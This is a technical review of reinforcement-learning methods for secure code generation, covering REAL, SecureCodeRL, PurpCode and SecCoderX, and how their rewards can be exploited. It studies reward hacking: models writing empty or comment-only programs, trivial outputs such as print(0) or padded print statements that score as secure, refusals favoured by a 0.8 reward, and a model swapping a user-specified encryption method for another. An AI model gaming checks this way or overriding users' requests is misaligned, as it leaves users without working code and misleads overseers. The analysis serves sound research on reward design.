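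The penalty for code that doesn't run could have caused the shift. Yao and colleagues say they changed only the reward signal for these runs, so the penalty presumably still applied. As an invented example, suppose half of the attempts with each kind of query pass every test and the other half pass none. The failed concatenated queries run but return the wrong rows, so they earn 0. Half of the failed bound queries have the wrong number of parameters, so they raise an exception and earn −1. The average reward is then 0.5 for concatenated queries and 0.25 for bound ones, although both pass equally often. Early in training, this difference could push the policy towards concatenation, and it might keep concatenating even after it could have learned to count parameters. However, concatenated queries can crash too, for instance if the program leaves out a quotation mark.

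Repeating the SafeSQL runs without the penalty would test this explanation. Running each setting with several random seeds would also help, since Yao and colleagues report a single figure for each. REAL is good evidence that training with unit-test rewards can make code much less secure, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or why.

### Empty programs

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues trained a model on the detector's score alone, using tasks from PurpleLLaMA, a secure-coding benchmark from Meta. The model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which earned full reward because they contain no vulnerabilities. REAL includes unit tests to prevent this reward hacking.

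The later runs with the detector alone didn't always do so much damage. On SafeSQL, the 7B model solved 55 tasks before training and 54 after, and all its programs were clean afterwards. Binding the parameters was enough to earn full reward, and the model had already been doing that most of the time, so it had little to gain from deleting its code.

Smaller models lost more functionality. The 3B model's share of working programs on SecCodePLT+ fell from 28.0% to 15.9%. On APPS+, 99.8% of the 0.5B model's programs passed MyPy, but the share that worked fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. Yao and colleagues don't say whether the failing programs were empty or wrong. A plausible explanation is that repairing code was harder for the smaller models than leaving parts of it out.

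With unit tests added, empty programs earn much less reward, although averaging the test and analyzer scores can still rate them as highly as working programs with an injection flaw. On SecCodePLT+, when models trained with the combined reward fell short of full reward, their code was usually clean but failed at least one test. The 7B model wrote 35 such programs out of 164, the 3B model 40 and the 0.5B model 66, while only 23, 22 and 31 programs worked but were flagged. Many of the clean programs may have been close to correct, since they could earn partial credit for the tests they passed.

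The order in which the model learned the two goals on SafeSQL is consistent with this. Yao and colleagues show programs the 0.5B model wrote for one task at different stages of training with the combined reward. The first version pasted user input into the query and required both price conditions to hold when the task asked for either. A later version bound its parameters but still had the logic error. The final version was correct and also converted the prices to numbers. In general, the detector's score levelled off earlier than the test score. This makes sense because the same repair works for every SafeSQL task, but the query's logic differs each time.

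### Can we trust the detector's scores?

REAL used the same detector to compute the reward and to grade the finished models, so the scores of models trained with the detector, either alone or combined with unit tests, don't come from a held-out measure.

This problem doesn't affect the runs with tests alone. The detector wasn't part of their reward, so it was a held-out measure, and training didn't reward those models for changing its ratings. The result can still be wrong if the detector makes mistakes. For example, a program might convert a price to a number before pasting it into the query. This is safe because a number can't contain SQL commands, but the detector might flag it anyway. If the models trained on tests alone wrote many programs like this, the 5.9% figure would be too low.

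Another of Yao and colleagues' experiments suggests that such errors don't account for the collapse. They replaced the detector in the combined reward with the datasets' security tests, which they call safety unit tests, and used the detector only to grade the models:

| Dataset | Model | Clean: unit tests only | Clean: with security tests | Clean: with detector | Works and clean: with security tests | Works and clean: with detector |
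|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 4.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 38.8 | 69.4 |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 8.2 | 88.2 | 100 | 74.1 | 84.7 |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 5.9 | 89.4 | 100 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 14.0 | 34.1 | 79.9 | 13.4 | 39.6 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28.0 | 46.3 | 84.8 | 24.4 | 60.4 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 34.8 | 47.0 | 82.9 | 31.7 | 61.6 |

On SafeSQL, adding security tests to the reward raised the share of clean programs from below 10% to more than 80% at every model size. The detector did not influence these models. If most of the flagged programs had been safe, a reward based on security tests would have done little to steer the policy away from them. So the programs written after training on unit tests alone were probably vulnerable.

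Yao and colleagues instead conclude from this experiment that the detector makes a better reward than security tests. The comparison favours the detector, because they graded both groups of models with it but trained only one group with it. A fair comparison would also grade both groups with security tests that neither had trained on.

Models trained with the detector also wrote more working programs than those trained with security tests, which is some independent evidence for their view because the detector doesn't affect that score. On SecCodePLT+, 75.6% of the 7B model's programs worked after training with the detector, compared with 63.4% after training with security tests. For the 0.5B model on SafeSQL, the figures were 76.5% and 45.9%. The detector may have given a more consistent signal from task to task, but the experiment doesn't test that.

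There is more reason to doubt the detector's scores on SecCodePLT+. When Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the dataset's safe reference solutions, 86.6% to 89.0% of the programs worked, but the detector passed only about 51% of them. Models trained with security tests never scored above 47% on the detector, and only models trained on the detector itself scored around 80% or more.

One explanation is that fine-tuning and security tests both left many real vulnerabilities. Another is that the detector flags many safe programs, and training on it mainly taught the models to write code in a form it doesn't flag. Which method looks best depends on which explanation is right. By the detector's count, REAL's joint score for the 7B model was 61.6%, compared with 46.3% for fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model wrote more working programs, so it would have the higher joint score if enough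 of the warnings about its code were false. Running the detector on the reference solutions would help decide between these explanations.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) retrained models on SecCodePLT+ using REAL's reward with its two parts weighted equally, then graded them with held-out tests. Func-sec@1 reached 57.1% at 7B but only 38.8% at 3B, where it eventually declined while the reward kept rising.

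SafeSQL's training and test tasks come from the same process of expanding seed programs, so a model that had learned one way of writing queries could do well on every task. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether the SafeSQL models also bind query parameters in larger programs or other kinds of task.

REAL outperformed the older methods that Dai and colleagues had criticized for making code safer by sacrificing functionality. With PromSec, which rewrites the prompt, 96.5% of the 3B model's SafeSQL programs were clean, but the share that worked fell from 60.0% to 20.0%. With REAL, 84.7% both worked and were clean.

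### Rewards that include Bandit

Bandit, the Python analyzer, is easier to add to a reward than a custom detector, but a good Bandit score may mean very little. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined it with unit tests to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on contest problems. The reward was

R = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · S

where S is the security score, reduced when Bandit finds problems, and F measures function in stages. A program gets F = 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything at all. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. Sijwali and Saha chose this scale because small models solve so few contest problems that a reward based only on tests would nearly always be zero.

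In an evaluation on 20 problems, Bandit found no issues in any of the model's programs, a perfect security score, but only one program (5%) passed any tests. The share of programs with valid syntax rose to 60%, from 45% after the initial supervised fine-tuning.

That fine-tuned model had also scored 100% for security, although 55% of its programs weren't valid Python. Programs that can't run evidently count as secure. This may also have affected Sijwali and Saha's tests of larger models before training. StarCoder2-7B's programs were clean 99.7% of the time but had valid syntax only 20.2% of the time. For DeepSeek-6.7B, the figures were 96.3% and 83.4%.

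Every program in the final evaluation had the same security score, so that part of the reward couldn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. It contributed 0.40 of the trained model's average reward of 0.41. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge this and call the work a pilot. As we saw with DeepCoder's training problems, contest tasks rarely call for code that could contain the flaws a static analyzer detects.

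A model could also exploit the staged score in a longer run. The program `print(0)` has valid syntax, runs and prints something, so it gets F = 0.6. Since it has no vulnerabilities, its total reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A program that passes every test but has a flaw serious enough to reduce S to 0 gets only 0.6. There is no sign that the model found this shortcut in the pilot, but a stronger policy might.

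Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used Bandit as one of many tools in a broader measure of code quality. Their other tools look for unused variables, missing documentation, overly complex functions, slow loops and similar problems. Each finding adds to a total W according to its severity, from 0.5 for a mere remark to 1 for a low-severity problem, 5 for a high-severity one and 10 for a critical one. The quality score is

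Q = 1 / (1 + W)

and the reward is 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.2 for correct formatting, each multiplied by a score from 0 to 1.

Under this formula, how much a vulnerability reduces the reward depends on what else is wrong with the program. A high-severity flaw in otherwise perfect code lowers Q from 1 to 0.17, which reduces the reward by 0.42. If the program already has five low-severity problems, the same flaw lowers Q from 0.17 to 0.09 and reduces the reward by only 0.04. The policy would therefore gain more reward by fixing a minor problem in a nearly perfect program than by fixing a vulnerability in a program with many problems.

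Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems and compared them with versions trained without the quality score. Quality improved in all three. The share of tests passed rose from 56.7% to 69.0% for Qwen 2.5 3B and changed little for Llama 3.2 3B. For OLMo 2 1B, it fell from 30.5% to 21.7%, although the total reward rose.

To check for reward hacking, REAL showed people 159 pairs of programs written by the two versions of the Qwen model, without revealing which version wrote which program. The raters preferred the program from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of the pairs. This is a held-out measure of general quality. The raters were asked only which program was better, and the study reports no separate security score.

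One of the published examples is a reason not to assume that security improved along with quality. The program written by the model trained for quality computes an MD5 hash of its input but never uses the hash. MD5 is a weak hash function of the kind the security checks are supposed to catch. The other model's program for the same task imports the hashing library but doesn't call it.

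## PurpCode: a commercial analyzer as a pass-or-fail reward

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate training tasks for function and security, whereas REAL rewards both in the same program. Some tasks reward Python programs that pass unit tests, and others reward code in which Amazon's commercial analyzer CodeGuru finds no serious problem. The recipe also trains models to refuse to help with cyberattacks. A University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign team developed it and used it to win the defenders' prize in an Amazon competition, where five university teams built coding assistants and five others attacked them.

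The trained models write much safer code than the models they started from, as measured by the analyzers. An independent comparison that ran the code found little sign of this improvement.

### Learning rules, then practising them

In the first stage, *rule learning*, the model learns to reason about security before it answers. Liu and colleagues give it a task along with general instructions for analysing a request, a list of allowed and forbidden content, and descriptions of the weaknesses likely to arise in the task, with good and bad examples. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning. Automatic checks reject the faulty ones, and one of the remaining answers becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. This example replaces the detailed guidance with a short reminder, so the model must learn to recall the relevant rule. For a task that involves loading a YAML settings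 file, for instance, the model should mention improper input validation (CWE-20) in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`, which in some versions can run code hidden in the file.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task. It covers far more tasks than the first stage and leaves out those the model already passed more than 70% of the time. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without rule learning was ineffective because the original model couldn't produce good enough security reasoning to reinforce.

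For the security tasks, Liu and colleagues collected about 92,000 code samples from vulnerability records, existing datasets and a language model told to break particular security rules. They kept the 7,288 that CodeGuru confirmed as vulnerable, which cover 90 types of weakness. The same language model then turned these samples into requests likely to produce similar code. Some requests don't mention the insecure method, some explicitly require it, and others include the beginning of a program whose obvious continuation is vulnerable.

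Each rollout faces only the checks that belong to its kind of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks in reinforcement learning | What a response must do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure coding | 78,000 | Contain no code that CodeGuru flags at medium severity or above |
| Ordinary coding problems | 46,000 | Pass the problem's tests |
| Questions about security | 11,000 | Answer appropriately, according to a judge model, without refusing |
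| Malicious requests | 8,000 | Give no harmful code or usable attack instructions, according to a judge model |

Every response must also put its safety analysis before its answer and avoid long repetitions.

Liu and colleagues describe tests for the ordinary problems but none for the secure-coding tasks, so a program written for one of those tasks can apparently earn full reward even if it doesn't work. This is the main difference from REAL.

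### Why a refusal earns 0.8

The basic rule is that a response scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it violates any of them. On secure-coding tasks, the model found that it could get full reward by writing no code at all, much as models trained on REAL's detector alone had learned to write empty programs. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the rule for these tasks:

- R = 1 if the response contains code and CodeGuru accepts it
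- R = 0.8 if the response is a refusal without code
- R = 0 if CodeGuru flags the code

PurpCode keeps some reward for refusals, on the grounds that a refusal is better than a vulnerable program and that some requests should be refused. For example, a user might ask for a program that sends email and tell the model to ignore security.

The average reward for an attempt equals the probability that CodeGuru accepts the model's code, while a refusal always receives 0.8. Refusing therefore gives a higher average reward whenever that probability is below 80%. After rule learning, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote secure code in 63% to 71% of cases on three security benchmarks. If the training tasks were about as hard, refusing would have given a higher reward than attempting an average task when reinforcement learning began.

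A lower reward for refusing would lower this threshold. With a refusal reward of 0.5, the policy would receive more reward on average by attempting any task on which it would succeed more than half the time. But it would also write vulnerable programs more often during training, and receive less reward for refusing requests that should be refused.

GRPO complicates the incentive, because a response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Here are the advantages for three possible groups of eight:

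| Group | Secure program | Refusal | Vulnerable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 secure, 1 refusal, 3 vulnerable | +0.85 | +0.43 | −1.28 |
| 1 refusal, 7 vulnerable | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 7 secure, 1 refusal | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |

In the first group, training reinforces the refusal about half as strongly as a secure program. In the second, the refusal gets +2.65, the same as a lone secure program would get among seven vulnerable ones. The difference between a reward of 0.8 and a reward of 1 has no effect there, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap when a group contains only two different rewards. For the same reason, training penalizes the refusal in the third group as much as it would a vulnerable program.

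Training therefore pushes the policy to refuse tasks it nearly always gets wrong and to attempt those it nearly always gets right. If the policy starts refusing a task every time, all eight rewards are 0.8 and all the advantages are zero, so it can no longer learn to write secure code from that task.

A policy might also find an easier way to earn full reward. The revised rule requires code, but nothing in its description requires the code to be useful. In answer to a request for a database lookup, the program `print("ready")` contains code and has no vulnerability, so it would earn 1. Liu and colleagues don't report any such programs, but most of their security benchmarks wouldn't detect them either. (SecCoderX includes a different safeguard against deleted code.)

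False or debatable warnings distort the incentive too. Liu and colleagues discuss a benchmark prompt for a function that hashes a string with SHA-1 and adds a prefix. CodeGuru flagged Claude Sonnet 4's answer because SHA-1 is vulnerable to collision attacks, in which an attacker makes two different inputs with the same hash. Liu and colleagues count this as a vulnerability that CodeQL missed, but the user had asked for SHA-1, and whether it's dangerous depends on what the hash is for. If this were a training task, following the instruction would earn 0, refusing would earn 0.8, and disobeying it by using a newer hash function would earn 1.

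### Refusals and coding ability after training

The other kinds of task discourage refusals, because a refusal fails the tests on an ordinary coding problem and the judge's check on a security question. To see whether this was enough, Liu and colleagues measured how often the models answered harmless requests. They used three existing benchmarks and a new one, XSCode, which contains 589 short coding requests. Six students spent 24 hours in total selecting them. The requests contain phrases associated with vulnerabilities, such as "raw query", but all have a safe solution. An answer counts only if CodeGuru also finds the code secure.

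| Benchmark (% answered) | 14B: original | 14B: rule learning | 14B: final | 32B: original | 32B: rule learning | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval FRR: harmless requests that look like cyberattacks | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSCode: harmless coding requests | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| XSTest: general requests | 86.8 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
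| PHTest: general requests | 90.6 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 98.6 |

After rule learning, the 32B model refused or failed to answer more than a third of the harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning reversed this. Both final models answered more of the requests in every benchmark than their starting models had, so the 0.8 reward didn't make them refuse indiscriminately.

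The reward could still have made the models refuse more selectively. The incentive to refuse is strongest on tasks where the model would probably write vulnerable code, but these benchmarks mostly contain requests with an easy safe answer. Liu and colleagues don't report a refusal rate for difficult secure-coding tasks.

The models also kept most of their ability to solve ordinary problems. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the 14B model's score rose from 79.9% to 82.4%, and the 32B model's stayed at 83.5%. On MBPP+, a similar set, the 14B model's score fell from 68.5% to 66.4%, and the 32B model's fell from 75.1% to 74.1%. These problems resemble the training tasks that were rewarded for passing tests, so the scores are weaker evidence of whether the models' code works on security-related tasks.

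### Making the analyzer fast enough

A static analyzer takes a long time to start, even for a ten-line program. Liu and colleagues first ran the analyzer in a separate process for each response, the way their training software ran other checks, but this slowed training too much.

PurpCode combined many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single project, so that CodeGuru started only once per batch. Several batches ran in parallel, each with roughly the same number of lines, so that no batch delayed the others. The unit tests and judge models started before the analysis and ran alongside it. With these changes, CodeGuru could check thousands of programs in under a minute.

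The training run needs this many checks partly because the model learns nothing from a group whose eight responses all get the same reward. DAPO, an existing method, samples further batches until it has enough groups with mixed rewards, but it has to restart generation and grading for each extra batch. Liu and colleagues instead use the share of groups with mixed rewards in the last step to decide how many tasks to sample in the next one. If they want 128 mixed groups and half of the groups in the last step were mixed, they sample 256 tasks and grade 2,048 responses. This reduced the average training step from 694 to 611 seconds.

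### Security scores from Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for their main model and from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, a version for long inputs, for most of their controlled comparisons. The percentages below are shares of secure code, except for CWEval, where the program must also work:

| Benchmark | Checked by | 14B: original | 14B: rule learning | 14B: final | 32B: original | 32B: rule learning | 32B: final |
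|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure coding | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Attacks from the competition | CodeGuru | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Mainly tests | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |

The 32B model also outscored five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on the first three benchmarks. The closest scored 72.3% on CyberSecEval, 57.3% on the competition attacks and 78.1% on CodeLMSec.

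CodeGuru also supplied the training reward, so the first two benchmarks aren't fully held out. The competition attacks show how a model could pass the analyzer's checks by learning a few habits. Although CodeGuru has more than 130 detectors, Liu and colleagues found only 35 types of vulnerability in the competition model's code over three tournaments. The three most common types accounted for 47% to 66% of the findings in each tournament. One was the *resource leak*, in which a program fails to close a file or connection. CodeGuru also frequently flagged network connections without a time limit. These are real defects, but a model that learns always to close files and set time limits will avoid many warnings without getting better at controlling who may see which records.

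The CyberSecEval score also covers languages that the security training didn't. The 32B model improved in all eight languages tested, for example from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java and from 56.4% to 66.1% in C. This suggests that what it learned in Python carried over to other languages. However, Liu and colleagues describe only CodeGuru's Python detectors and don't explain how they graded C or Rust programs.

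CodeLMSec is better evidence because it checks code with CodeQL, which played no part in the reward. The large gains there show that the models didn't merely learn to exploit gaps in CodeGuru's rules. But CodeLMSec doesn't check whether a program works, and it seems to count refusals as secure. A model trained with SafeCoder, one of the fine-tuning methods Dai and colleagues had criticized, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks. Liu and colleagues attribute its security scores largely to refusals.

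CWEval is the only one of the four that requires a program to be both functional and secure, and the gains on it are small. On its 25 Python tasks, the 14B model went from 12 successes to 13 and the 32B model from 10 to 12. A 14B model trained with ProSec's preference pairs succeeded on 14.

The version of the paper in the competition's proceedings also compares PurpCode-32B with the five other models on CWEval. PurpCode-32B came last with 48%, while the others scored 52% to 84%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its weaker general coding ability, which is plausible because it started from an older model. Another version of the paper omits the comparison.

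### An independent test

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on secure code generation and tested several methods in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security). They compared an untuned Qwen2.5-14B with SafeCoder and PurpCode models of the same size. They used two benchmarks that run each program on functional tests and attacks, rather than an analyzer. The full CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, and BaxBench has 392 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application.

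| Model | CWEval: works (%) | CWEval: works and is secure (%) | BaxBench: works (%) | BaxBench: works and is secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9 | 41.2 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| SafeCoder | 65.5 | 40.3 | 17.1 | 8.4 |
| PurpCode | 51.3 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 4.6 |

PurpCode showed no gains on CWEval. It wrote working programs for 61 tasks, compared with 82 for the untuned model, and programs that were both working and secure for 36, compared with 49. The share of working programs that were secure was almost the same, at 59.0% for PurpCode and 59.8% for the untuned model. With a simple prompt asking for secure code and no training, the untuned model wrote working and secure programs for 42.9% of tasks, a higher share than PurpCode's.

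PurpCode produced 18 working and secure applications on BaxBench and the untuned model produced 15, a difference too small to show which is better. Patir and colleagues write that PurpCode did worse on both benchmarks, but it was slightly ahead in their own BaxBench figures. A larger share of PurpCode's working applications resisted the attacks (46% compared with 30%), but only 39 of its applications worked. SafeCoder's lead is also uncertain because an appendix gives its joint score as 4.8% instead of 8.4%.

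The two teams' results for the same Python tasks in CWEval also disagree. PurpCode solved 13 of the 25 in Liu and colleagues' evaluation but only 7 in Patir and colleagues', where the untuned model solved 15. SafeCoder moved the other way, from 5 to 14. Differences in the setup may explain part of this:

- Patir and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the common starting point, but PurpCode's 14B model started from the long-input version. That version solved only 12 of the Python tasks before PurpCode training, so PurpCode may have started at a disadvantage.
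- Liu and colleagues gave every model a system prompt with safety guidelines and a warning that static analyzers would check its code. PurpCode trained with nearly the same prompt. Patir and colleagues used the benchmarks' default settings, so the model may have had to work without it.
- A refusal counts as a failure in tests of this kind. Patir and colleagues don't report how many of PurpCode's failures were refusals.

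PurpCode's use of different rewards for different tasks could be another cause. The model had to write working code only on ordinary problems, and it kept its scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which resemble them. CWEval's tasks are more like the secure-coding tasks, where an unflagged program could earn full reward whether or not it worked. A policy might learn to prioritize working code only on ordinary problems. It might also replace what the user requested with something that seems safer. Patir and colleagues saw this in another model, which they had prompted to criticize its own code. It replaced the encryption method specified in the task with a more modern one, and the program failed its functional test. Neither team tested whether this explains PurpCode's results. Retraining PurpCode with unit tests added to the secure-coding tasks, while keeping CodeGuru, would test this explanation.

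Lack of security knowledge is a less likely explanation. Patir and colleagues also gave the models 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules, and both models answered most of them correctly. The untuned model scored 90.6% and PurpCode 88.9%, so rule learning hadn't improved performance on such questions.

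## SecCoderX: a trained vulnerability detector in place of an analyzer

REAL and PurpCode both take their security signal from a static analyzer. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to detect vulnerabilities and reward the policy based on what it detects. (They are a different team from the one behind LSCBench.) Their method, SecCoderX, uses no unit tests. It raised a combined score for functionality and security by 2 to 3.5 percentage points in three small code models, while two older methods lowered it. Most of the evidence for that gain comes from a benchmark where another language model judged whether the code worked.

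### Analyzers in the training loop

Wu and colleagues raise three objections to using analyzers as a source of reward. First, an analyzer has rules only for certain weaknesses in certain languages, so a program with any other flaw earns full reward. Second, analysis can be slow, since CodeQL may have to run many rules on each program and a training step can involve thousands of programs. Third, many analyzers need code that compiles, but training tasks often ask for a single C or Java function, which may not compile without the rest of its project.

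Speed is the weakest of the three objections, since PurpCode's developers made CodeGuru fast enough by sending it programs in batches. But their security training used only Python, which needs no compiling, so their success doesn't answer the objection about code that won't compile.

Coverage is a more serious problem. Le and colleagues, who developed FALCON, tested CodeQL on programs written for CWEval's tasks, and it flagged only 33.6% of the vulnerable programs, along with 18.0% of the secure ones. In the same test, GPT-5.2 read the source code and flagged 72.0% of the vulnerable programs but also 50.4% of the secure ones. SecCoderX depends on a much smaller model doing better because it has been trained to detect vulnerabilities and is told which weakness to look for.

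### From vulnerability records to coding tasks

Researchers have collected many thousands of vulnerable functions from public projects, usually with the repaired version and a CWE number. These records are useful for training detectors, but they don't include a request that would lead a model to write the code. SecCoderX creates such requests in two steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a vulnerable function and invents 5 or 10 software projects that might need something similar. It invents 10 for weaknesses with fewer than 1,000 examples.
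2. For each weakness, the pipeline samples up to 1,000 of these projects and assigns each a random language from C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. A language model then writes a coding task that is likely to lead to the weakness, without mentioning it or asking for unsafe code.

The result is about 24,000 prompts covering 24 weakness types.

One of the original functions reads a default folder from a configuration file. Its weakness is *link following* (CWE-59), in which an attacker plants a link that redirects the program to another file or folder. The pipeline used this function to produce a Python task about storing the output of automated builds, a Java task about checking a deployment folder, and a JavaScript task about finding plugins for music software.

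A secure answer can be hard to define, as in the JavaScript task. The function receives a list of paths and must return those that are existing folders. A plain solution accepts links to folders, which could be dangerous if an attacker controls the links but useful to a musician who keeps plugins on another disk. The task doesn't specify whether to accept links, so what the policy learns effectively depends on the detector's verdict.

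### Training the detector

The detector starts as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first stage of training uses about 37,000 labelled examples, each with an explanation by GPT-4.1. Each explanation describes what the code does, lists the weaknesses it might have, then checks each one. The second stage uses GRPO on another dataset, R2Vul, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

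During policy training, the detector receives each program together with the CWE that the program's task was designed to provoke, so its check is more specific than an open search. Naming the weakness raised the detector's average *precision* (the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable) from 54.0% to 59.4%, and its *recall* (the share of vulnerable programs that it flags) from 78.8% to 81.2%.

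The second stage raised recall from 62.9% to 81.2% but lowered precision from 64.3% to 59.4%, so the detector found more vulnerabilities partly by flagging more code.

In one published example, the detector also reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reason. The code, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, can write outside its allotted memory. The trained detector calls it vulnerable, but says the code writes to memory before checking whether the position is too large. The check actually comes first, but it doesn't rule out negative positions, which the detector's explanation doesn't mention. GRPO training rewards only the verdict, so it would reinforce this faulty explanation as strongly as a sound one.

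### What the errors mean for a policy

Precision and recall don't directly tell us how often the detector flags secure code, which also depends on how many of the test programs are vulnerable. Datasets of this kind usually pair each vulnerable function with its repair. If half the programs in each benchmark are vulnerable, the false-alarm rate is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

which gives these results:

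| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Implied false alarms (% of secure programs) | Recall minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 50.3 | 80.7 | 80 | 1 |
| SVEN | 57.9 | 84.0 | 61 | 23 |
| ProSec | 56.6 | 89.2 | 68 | 21 |
| R2Vul | 72.7 | 71.0 | 27 | 44 |
| Average | 59.4 | 81.2 | 59 | 22 |

Under this assumption, the detector flags more than half of all secure programs. It performs best on R2Vul, the dataset it was trained on, and close to chance on PrimeVul, which consists of C and C++ functions.

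Wu and colleagues compare detectors by their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their detector averages 67.9%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 65.1%. But if half the programs are vulnerable, a detector that flags every program has an F1 of 66.7%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the reward is reliable.

A policy can still learn from an unreliable detector. The last column of the table gives, in percentage points, the quantity that *Rate or Fate?* calls J. This quantity determines whether training favours good or bad answers. Under GRPO, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At J = 0.22, training still moves the policy towards secure code, but more slowly than with an accurate detector. At J = 0.01, it barely moves the policy.

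If a policy writes 50 secure and 50 vulnerable programs, a detector with the average error rates passes about 21 of the secure programs and 9 of the vulnerable ones. Nearly a third of the programs it rewards as secure are vulnerable, and most of the secure programs get no reward.

The formula also assumes that errors are random, so the policy can't learn to cause or avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that reward bad answers and that a policy can learn to trigger may halt progress or cause collapse. One of those studies planted such errors in the reward for arithmetic problems. When any answer containing the word "python" earned full reward, the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate reward. The policy didn't exploit a planted error that worked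 only half the time.

For SecCoderX, the dangerous errors are therefore missed vulnerabilities, especially those the detector misses consistently. The detector reads the whole program, so a policy might learn to add a reassuring comment such as "input already validated". Wu and colleagues don't report testing for this. False alarms can also discourage the policy from using any pattern that the detector regularly flags, even where the pattern is safe.

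A C function from the evaluation, which adds a slash to the end of a string, may show such a habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reserved enough memory for the result and copied the string with `strcpy`, which doesn't check how much space is available. After training, it measured the string once and copied exactly that many characters. Wu and colleagues describe the first version as an overflow risk because another part of the program could lengthen the string between the allocation and the copy, though both versions are safe if the string doesn't change.

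### Length and structure in place of unit tests

A reward based only on the detector would favour empty programs, as REAL's developers found with their analyzer. Wu and colleagues considered unit tests too expensive to write for so many prompts, and language-model judges too expensive or too unreliable. Instead, they assumed that a secure program should look much like the program the model would have written before training.

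The original model writes one reference answer for every prompt. Prompts with reference answers shorter than five lines are left out. The reward then compares each rollout with the reference in two ways.

The first is length. If Δ is the relative change in the number of lines, the length score is

- r_len = 1 if the rollout is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer
- r_len = −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter
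- r_len = −2 otherwise

The range allows more room for additions because security repairs usually add code, such as a check on the input.

The second comparison uses *syntax trees*, which represent a program as nested parts, such as a call inside a loop inside a function. The similarity score r_ast is the fraction of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the rollout, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

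Two further scores complete the reward. The detector's score r_vul is 2 if it finds no vulnerability and 0 if it finds one, and r_fmt is 1 if the code is in a properly marked block. The full formula is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

The last term is an interaction that makes a secure verdict worth more when the program keeps the length and structure of the original. Here is the calculation for three rollouts, all correctly formatted:

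| Rollout | Format | Detector | Length | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Secure but nearly empty, similarity 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4 | −3 |

An almost empty program now scores well below a vulnerable one, so deleting the code no longer raises the reward. But the formula still allows other exploits. If the original answer has ten lines, ten harmless print statements have the right length and no vulnerability. Even with zero similarity, they score 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6, three times as much as a working lookup with an injection flaw.

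The interaction can also make a long secure program score lower than a vulnerable one of the same length. Suppose the original answer is a five-line function that downloads a page, and a secure version adds three lines to refuse addresses inside the local network. The secure version is 60% longer, so its length score is −2. If its similarity is 0.9, its total is 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.6 = −6.6, while a vulnerable program of the same length gets −1. The secure version would score higher if it resembled the original less, because a negative length score turns similarity into a penalty.

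Missed vulnerabilities create a third problem. An exact copy of the original answer has a similarity of 1, so it earns the maximum reward of 8 if the detector passes it. A copy of a vulnerable original can therefore score higher than a secure version with a similarity of 0.8. At the detector's average error rates, the secure version still has the higher expected reward, about 4.3 against 3.1. At the error rates implied for PrimeVul, the vulnerable copy's expected reward is very slightly higher.

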